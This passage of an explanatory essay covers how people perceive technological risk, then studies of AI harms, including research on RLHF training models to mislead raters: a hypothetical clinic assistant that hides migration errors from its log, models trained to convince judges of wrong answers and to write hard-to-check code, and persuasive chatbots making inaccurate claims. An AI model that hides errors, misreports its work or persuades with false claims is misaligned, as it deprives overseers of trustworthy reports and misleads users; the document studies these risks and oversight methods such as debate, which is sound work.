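The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The unknown factor was a much weaker predictor, so people don't generally think a technology is dangerous just because it is new.

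Specialists' ratings followed expected deaths per year more closely than lay people's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk specialists ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, but the specialists ranked them 7th. When researchers repeated the original study with Americans almost 40 years later, the order of the hazards had hardly changed. Two factors still explained the order, and dread had become more important.

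The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the paradigm's most persistent critic, pointed out that its impressive correlations came from averages over many people, while the same characteristics explained only around a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. Averaging can produce this gap. Suppose a characteristic contributes 1 unit to the variation in ratings and personal differences contribute 4. The characteristic then explains 20% of the variation between individual ratings. In averages over 100 people, personal differences contribute only 0.04 units, so the same characteristic explains 96%. Sjöberg also thought the list of characteristics left out an important one, whether people feel that a technology interferes with nature. Part of the correlation between dread and perceived risk may also be built in, because much of what someone means by calling a hazard "risky" is that it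 could kill thousands.

Raters' personal differences also largely cancel out in a reward model. But if raters share a tendency to mark frightening subjects as harmful, the model will learn that tendency, even if it explains little about any one rater's judgments. This is only an inference, since the psychometric studies asked about whole technologies, not a chatbot's answers.

Individual psychology is also only part of the explanation. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern. They proposed that news media, campaigners and institutions can strengthen or weaken alarm about a hazard as they pass on information about it. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but many people took it as a sign that the technology was out of control.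 The framework can account for both overreaction and neglect, so it can't by itself predict which a new technology will get.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol got both reactions. In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that was making the additive. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", New York City banned it, and the manufacturer suspended sales while the government investigated.

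At a conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust fumes would do its damage so gradually that nearly every car would run on leaded petrol before anyone noticed. A government committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear poisoning. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but added that longer exposure might give a different result and asked for more publicly funded research. The government didn't fund any, and for about forty years most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry.

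Robert Kehoe, the leading industry scientist, had found lead in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that these people had absorbed lead too, and that Kehoe had mistaken the usual level for the natural one, which was about a hundred times lower.

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in children's milk teeth. Children with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, and their teachers reported more trouble in class. No parent could see a four-point loss in one child, but if a whole population's average falls from 100 to 96 and the spread stays the same, the share scoring below 70 rises from about 2% to about 4%.

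The United States had begun to reduce the lead in petrol a few years earlier, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in the amount of lead in petrol. The country banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

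Needleman later told the story himself, with David Gee, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such histories. People reacted within weeks to the sudden, frightening harm, although it affected only the factories, which then improved their safety measures. The much larger harm came late and was thinly spread, and by then leaded petrol was familiar.

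### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, from 2001, covers fourteen hazards. It dates the first clear warning about X-rays and other radiation to 1896, about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs to 1974. There had been good reason to think CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, were safe, because unlike the gases they replaced, they did not poison people or catch fire. The agency says governments wait partly because the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on someone identifiable, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign.

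All the cases in the first volume were missed harms, because the editors were looking for warnings that people had ignored. They also invited industry to suggest cases where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such cases and found 88 that someone had called a false alarm, but accepted only four of them as false alarms.

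About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence didn't yet settle whether there was a risk. In most of the remaining cases, no regulator had acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about weighing one risk against another. The four that did prove to be false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

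Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, but their counts can't establish this. The 88 cases are a sample of complaints, mostly from a handful of books written mainly by critics of regulation, and the fourteen hazards in the first volume were drawn from disasters. To compare the two kinds of error, someone would have to list the warnings about new technologies in a given period, including forgotten ones, and check whether each was right.

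Their definition also counts a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted and scientists later became highly confident that the risk did not exist. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no authority restricted the vaccine. Yet that claim was a damaging false alarm in the ordinary sense, since it was false and British vaccination rates fell. It is also difficult to become highly confident that something never causes cancer, so an alarm can stay in the undecided third for decades. If a regulator bans a technology outright, the evidence that would have cleared it may never appear.

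The four accepted cases provide little evidence about new technology. Influenza and maize disease are natural, and people had used saccharin for almost a century when the United States required a warning label in 1977. Only irradiation, which kills bacteria in food, was both unfamiliar and frightening. American regulators stopped approving new uses of it in the late 1960s and started again in the early 1980s. The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs, so the delay probably caused some food poisoning.

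In the swine flu case, people overrated one harm and underrated another. In January 1976 twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution" and set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. It affected one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million others, which implies 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. Ford's advisers had overrated the flu, and many of them thought there was little to lose by vaccinating everyone. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was unreasonable given what scientists knew at the time, even though it rested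 on a judgement that turned out wrong about actual harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher David Collingridge drew a general problem from such histories, including that of leaded petrol. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

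Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve this problem. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of turning out to be harmful, and restricting it now would lose 10 units of benefit. Waiting loses nothing if the product is harmless and 60 units if it is harmful, counting both the damage done in the meantime and the expense of a late change. The average loss from waiting is 12 units, so restricting the product now is better. If the makers keep the product easy to change, which reduces the 60 to 30, the average loss from waiting falls to 6 units and waiting is better. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the probability of harm early on.

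Some AI systems are unusually easy to correct. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing the sycophantic one. But a developer can't take back copies of a model that people have downloaded, and even when it controls the model, withdrawing it may hurt users who have come to depend on it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected complaints from Reddit and found that a growing number came from people grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued. Society also has less time to learn about the risks of AI than it had with petrol. The second volume of *Late lessons*, as PreventionWeb summarises it, warns that new technologies now spread round the world so quickly that society may be unable to understand their risks fast enough.

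### What developers and researchers expect

Comparing the harm people expect from AI with what happens should show whether they misjudge it. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) attempted this comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They took developers' expectations from about 461,000 *model cards*, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face; researchers' expectations from a repository of 967 risks drawn from academic and industry frameworks; and actual events from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports. A language model sorted most of the material into seven categories. The table shows four of them, as shares of everything in each source.

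| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about biased or offensive output and technical failures, which made up 81% of the risks they mentioned but 51% of the incidents. They wrote little about what people might do with a working model. One developer correctly warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but readers wouldn't know from this to expect the deepfake videos used to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

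The developers' figures are a poor guide to what they privately foresee. Only 14% of the model cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Many of the rest were copies of one another. The data therefore don't show whether a developer who didn't mention fraud never thought about it or just never filled in the form.

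The researchers' figure of 18% for social and economic harm is more than four times that harm's share of incidents. The researchers may be exaggerating the danger, but Rao and colleagues defend them, arguing that such harm develops slowly, is hard to trace and seldom makes the news. The incident database can't show which explanation is right, because it would miss the harm if Rao and colleagues are correct.

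### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used these filings to find out which AI harms companies disclose. Of the 9,001 incidents they collected, 1,901 involved a company that had filed reports both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and filings by type of risk, with human checks.

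In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false statements by a chatbot or crashes of cars with driver assistance, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had an incident of each kind in November 2024. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of failure that its filings covered. Changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, which its filings did not cover.

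Unfamiliarity could explain part of this, since companies disclosed more as they gained experience. The share of system failures with no disclosure fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For stereotyping and toxic content aimed at groups, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But for harm to society, it barely changed, from 99% to 96%. If companies had left these risks out only because they were new, some should have appeared in the filings by now. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest instead that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. For example, people can sue a company that violates their privacy, but they usually can't sue because their newspaper has lost its audience.

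A company may foresee a risk but leave it out of its filing because it thinks the risk is unimportant to investors. Disclosures are also often vague. Nearly half of the correct matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked were based on a general sentence about the company's AI. After an incident involving a risk they had already disclosed, companies left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only vague changes in another 44%.

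### What the public notices

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about imaginary incidents involving a fictional chatbot. The 24 scenarios draw on publicly reported incidents and illustrate twelve ways such a system can fail. Participants widely recognised failures that show in the output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as problems caused by how a developer collects data.

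The participants thought of many different risks and weren't complacent, but they missed the causes that a user can't see. This weakness differs from the exaggerated fear that critics of regulation describe. Li and colleagues also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, so knowledge doesn't seem to make people less worried, at least for this technology.

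### Why incident records favour visible harm

Both comparisons with incidents rely on records that, like the incident records described at the start, include only harm that someone noticed and reported. If $N_i$ is the number of harmful events of kind $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that such an event gets into the database, its share of the recorded incidents is

$$r_i=\frac{N_iq_i}{\sum_j N_jq_j}$$

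A chatbot that tells a student to die leaves a transcript and makes a headline, so $q$, the chance that the harm is recorded, is fairly high. A worker who slowly loses her skills because she relies on an assistant will probably never appear in the news. Even moderate differences in $q$ can distort the result. If social and economic harms were one-fifth as likely as other harms to be recorded, their 4% of recorded incidents would correspond to about 17% of all harmful events, close to the researchers' 18%. The records therefore don't rule out the researchers' figure, though it could still be wrong, because nobody has measured $q$.

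Rao's and Allmendinger's groups both acknowledge that media coverage shapes their data. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases contain too many incidents from large, English-speaking companies. Each incident also counts equally in the shares, whether it embarrassed one person or injured fifty.

Looking beyond the news helps somewhat. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The posts included problems missing from expert lists, such as particular kinds of privacy violation. In a check, however, about 30% of the selected posts did not describe such harm. The collection also deliberately includes fear of future harm, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. The posts are better evidence of apparent harm than of actual harm, and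 they leave out harm that people haven't noticed.

Records of security failures have the same gap. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a widely used list of security risks in software built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a ranking by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 incidents. Agreement was weak, at about 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement, and the margin of error included 0. For three risks, they couldn't estimate how many real cases their incident data would include, so they used only the experts' vote. One of these was the corruption of a model's training data, which attackers have good reason to hide.

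### Novices in a biology laboratory

Incident records are least useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The risk that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons would score high on both of Slovic's factors, because it involves a new technology and a possible mass killing. Raters might therefore rate harmless answers to biology questions as harmful, which can lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. But if the danger is real, many people could die before incident records confirm it.

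Hong and colleagues tested part of this fear in a randomised trial, published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Internet access is the right baseline because much of what a novice could learn from a chatbot is already online. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the whole core sequence of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the language-model group, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

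The result provides no evidence that the models made the difference between failure and success. It is also a reason not to judge danger from text alone, because an answer may alarm a rater, and may even be correct, without enabling a novice to do the work.

But with only nine successes in total, the study can't rule out a substantial effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Another analysis pooled the individual tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a moderate hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling.

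The trial also measured ordinary novices over a limited time, so it provides little evidence about people with training, or about someone determined enough to keep trying for a year. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a small increase in the number of people able to make one could matter more than the average novice's performance.

The language models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The trial's finding of no clear effect doesn't carry over to these newer models. Hong and colleagues needed months to run and publish the trial, so by the time a repeat with today's models was published, developers would probably have replaced those models too.

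## Can persuasive presentation hide harm from those who judge it?

The novices in the biology trial had to do the laboratory work, which showed whether the chatbots' answers had helped them. Most raters can rely only on the answer, and the system they are rating determined everything about it, including its tone, its order and what it left out.

A rater can misjudge an answer because she lacks information or because the answer misleads her. If she approves an answer that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol because she doesn't know the right one, she lacks information. If the chatbot adds that children's hospitals use this dose, and she therefore doesn't look it up, the answer has misled her. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing other raters the dose without this claim. If they accept it just as often, the claim made no difference. A rater who lacks information needs a dosing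 table, but a misled rater may already have one and see no reason to check it.

### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a system when the rater sees only part of what it did. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $G(s)$ how good it was. The rater sees only $O(s)$, for example a log file. From this she forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind the log. The value she puts on what happened is then

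$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

$J$ is the average of $G$ over everything a system does, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Developers want a high $J$, but Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF teaches the system to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, even with unlimited comparisons from a rater who judges consistently. The same holds for direct preference optimisation.

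The rater's overestimation is $E^+=\max\{0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G\}$, and her underestimation is $E^-=\max\{0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}\}$. Compared with the best possible system, a trained system shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises both the average overestimation and $J_{\text{obs}}$, so that it looks better than it is. It shows *overjustification* if it lowers both the average underestimation and $J$, so that it gives up real performance to look good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the time would have been better spent planning the next steps. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

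If training on partial views leads to a system that is not the best one, it must show at least one of the two. The proof is short. For any course of events, $G_{\text{obs}}-G=E^+-E^-$, so the averages satisfy

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

The trained system has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best system, so the left side is larger for the trained system. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

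### A clinic's missing appointments

Suppose an AI assistant moves a clinic's appointments to new software overnight. The move succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise loses some appointments. In the morning the manager reads the log but doesn't check the appointments. A successful move is worth 10. If the log shows an error, the staff restore the missing appointments and the night's work is worth 0. If the assistant has hidden the error, patients arrive when nobody expects them and the night's work is worth −10.

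The assistant can keep an ordinary log, which shows only errors. It can suppress error messages, which leaves the log blank whatever happens. Or it can keep a detailed log that proves a successful move but takes so long to read that it subtracts 1 point either way.

The manager's view depends on how she interprets a blank log. A trusting manager thinks there is a 90% chance that the move succeeded and a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error, so she values a blank log at 9 − 1 = 8. A wary manager puts the chance of success at 60% and values it at 6 − 4 = 2.

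| What the assistant does | True average ($J$) | Average as the trusting manager sees it | Average as the wary manager sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary log | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Hides errors | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Keeps a detailed log | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The trusting manager gives higher ratings when errors are hidden. On the 40% of nights when the move fails, she then values a loss of 10 as a gain of 8. This raises her average overestimation from 0 to 7.2, which is deceptive inflation. The wary manager gives higher ratings when the log is detailed. Choosing the detailed log is overjustification, because it reduces her average underestimation from 4.8 to 0 but leaves the clinic 1 point worse off than the ordinary log would.

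The ordinary log is the best of the three, but it never scores highest, however much the manager trusts a blank log. If she puts the chance of success behind a blank log below 75%, the detailed log scores highest, and if she puts it above 75%, hiding errors does. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no model of the rater leads to a good result. The gap between rated and actual results closes if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A manager who knew that this assistant hides every error would value its blank logs at 2, which is correct on average. But she would then hardly need the log, and Lang and colleagues regard the case as unrealistic.

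Lang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated agents that install software and can hide error messages or write long logs. The agents switched from one behaviour to another at almost exactly the levels of trust that the theory predicts. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. An algorithm that knew what the rater believed when she saw each log found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The fourth failed because the ratings didn't contain enough information. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, her choices can reveal how much she values them on average but not how much she values each. In that test, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. A reward can therefore fit her choices perfectly even if it is too high for success with the messages suppressed and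 too low for success with them left on. Such a reward can teach the agent to hide errors.

The theory leaves out what an assistant tells the rater about its work, though language models give such accounts all the time. In the theory, the rater's view depends only on what happened, so the assistant can hide an error but can't write the manager a reassuring summary. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her they are growing, but they leave that problem for later work. The chatbots that oversold televisions in the simulated shops could also influence customers' beliefs through what they told them.

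### Wrong answers that convinced people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in human judges, using two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

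The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In a pilot study, judges usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

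| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The abstract gives the increases in accepted wrong answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both tasks. The models hardly improved at the tasks, although judges approved of their answers 6 to 14 points more often.

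The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which judges noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program from the trained model passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the judge's. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

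Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

### Bugs in the training set-up

Researchers dispute how much this result shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented at ICLR in 2026. They conclude that major bugs may explain much of the effect.

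On the reading task, the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens before the model received it. The critics estimate, based on GPT-4o's judgement, that about 88% of the shortened training passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

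They then corrected the version that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The reward still rose during training, but accuracy rose too, to over 70%. With the original code, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

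In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but removed most of the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little about the right answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why that model's accuracy fell. The decline may have depended on the use of an older model or on the wording of its instructions.

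The correction also has limits. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun either the programming task or the version with the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics nevertheless say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

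Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They argued that a reward model without the passage imitates a person who has too little time to check a long text. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. But the original paper didn't mention either restriction, and it described the training as standard.

The judges' decisions still count as evidence, because people who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the training, and the critique doesn't explain that away. But the reward model used in the training didn't have the passage, which puts it in much the same position as the manager with her log. The arguments that scored well with it also worked on people who could have checked them but had only three minutes. The reading experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that a system trained by a grader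 who can't check its answers may become better at convincing people who can. It gives no reliable estimate of how often training has this effect when the grader has the relevant facts. The programming result holds up better, but it comes from ten students and a reward that covered only two easy tests.

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive for a system to mislead people, and they say that products trained on users' ratings have already done so. But they doubt that this experiment measured how strong the effect is when developers train on the judgements of paid raters.

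### More persuasive and less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is a much larger study that looked at persuasion directly. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also had an AI model with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

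The checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight styles of argument, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. When GPT-4o argued this way, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% when it used other styles.

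| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the replies that a reward model predicts will persuade (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on copies of successful conversations (Llama models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
| Moving from GPT-4o of August 2024 to the version of March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The method in the first row is the closest to how developers train with a reward model. The researchers trained the reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The system then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This procedure doesn't reward claims for being false. The second row shows that persuasion training doesn't always reduce accuracy, though in that case it didn't increase persuasion either.

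Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up facts, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but the model became no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasiveness. This is only mildly reassuring, because if false claims persuade as well as true ones, training a system on what persuades people does not reward the effort of checking facts.

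### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner and were not told whether it was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included people who had won places through a four-round tournament among 1,154 people, and elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

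| Human persuaders | Average change in attitude they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI's effect was still about 4 points larger.

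The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

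Participants could hardly tell when a conversation partner was making inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Someone who rates such a conversation for honesty or usefulness will therefore give much the same rating whether the claims are accurate or not.

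In the last experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers also detected no effect of the AI or the human persuaders on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the conversation. An earlier follow-up, in the *Science* study, found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

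### From a changed mind to harm

Both studies measure what people believed or did after a conversation, not whether it left them worse off. We cannot say that a person who moves ten points towards a housing policy has been harmed without knowing whether the policy is bad, and reasonable people disagree about that. A donor who gives 21 pence more loses that money, but the charity gains it and she may be glad she gave.

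Estimating harm also requires knowing what the conversation replaced. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, and that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. A voter who would otherwise have read a dishonest leaflet may be better informed after talking to a chatbot that gets a fifth of its facts wrong. It also matters whether she believes the false claims, and asking whether she supports a policy doesn't measure this. She would then have to act on those claims, before the effect fades, in a way that harms her or someone else. Researchers could test for such harm from chatbot advice about money or health by comparing users' losses or symptoms months later with those of people who consulted an ordinary source.

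The participants were also not working as raters. They were asked to talk and then give an opinion, and nobody told them to look for errors or paid them for finding any. A trained rater with a guideline and a search engine would probably catch more. Wen's judges were closer to raters, since they knew the answer might be wrong and earned more for judging it correctly, yet many still accepted wrong answers.

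### Opponents and critics

If one persuasive AI system can mislead a judge, a second might point out where the first is wrong. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one system, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in another model's work.

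The best-known debate experiments used the same collection of reading passages as Wen's. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate helps judges who can't read the passage themselves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

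This seems to contradict Wen's result, although the two experiments were similar. Wen and colleagues even fitted their task-specific reward model to judgements collected by Khan's group. But in Khan's debates, an opponent could answer each argument, and a tool showed judges which quotations really appeared in the passage. Chandna and colleagues point out that the reward model in Wen's experiment had neither. A more persuasive adviser seems to have helped judges find the truth when they had an opponent and a way to check quotations, whereas training for approval without these aids produced arguments that hid mistakes.

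The argument for debate depends on true objections being easier to defend than false ones. Suppose a judge sees 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Alone, she accepts 65 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, so she judges 35 + 80 = 115 of the 200 correctly. A critic then talks her out of 45% of the wrong answers she would have accepted, but only 15% of the right ones. She now accepts about 36 wrong answers and 68 right ones, and judges 132 correctly. If the critic is just as convincing against right answers, and talks her out of 45% of those too, she accepts only 44 of them and judges 108 correctly, fewer than she did alone.

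The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt the assumption. If people can barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a second stream of 37 claims may confuse them more than it helps. But nobody answered the persuader in those experiments, so they can't show whether participants would have recognised a false claim once someone pointed it out. Requiring both sides to be brief would remove the advantage of making more claims, but it would restrict the honest side just as much. Checking quotations would help more because it hinders only the side that invents them.

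The same issue arises with models that write critiques to help human judges. Saunders and colleagues (2022) used such models, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reported that they help people find faults in code. Wen and colleagues noted that, apart from Saunders's, most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds ordinary bugs well may be much worse at finding the ones that remain after training has removed everything a judge would notice.

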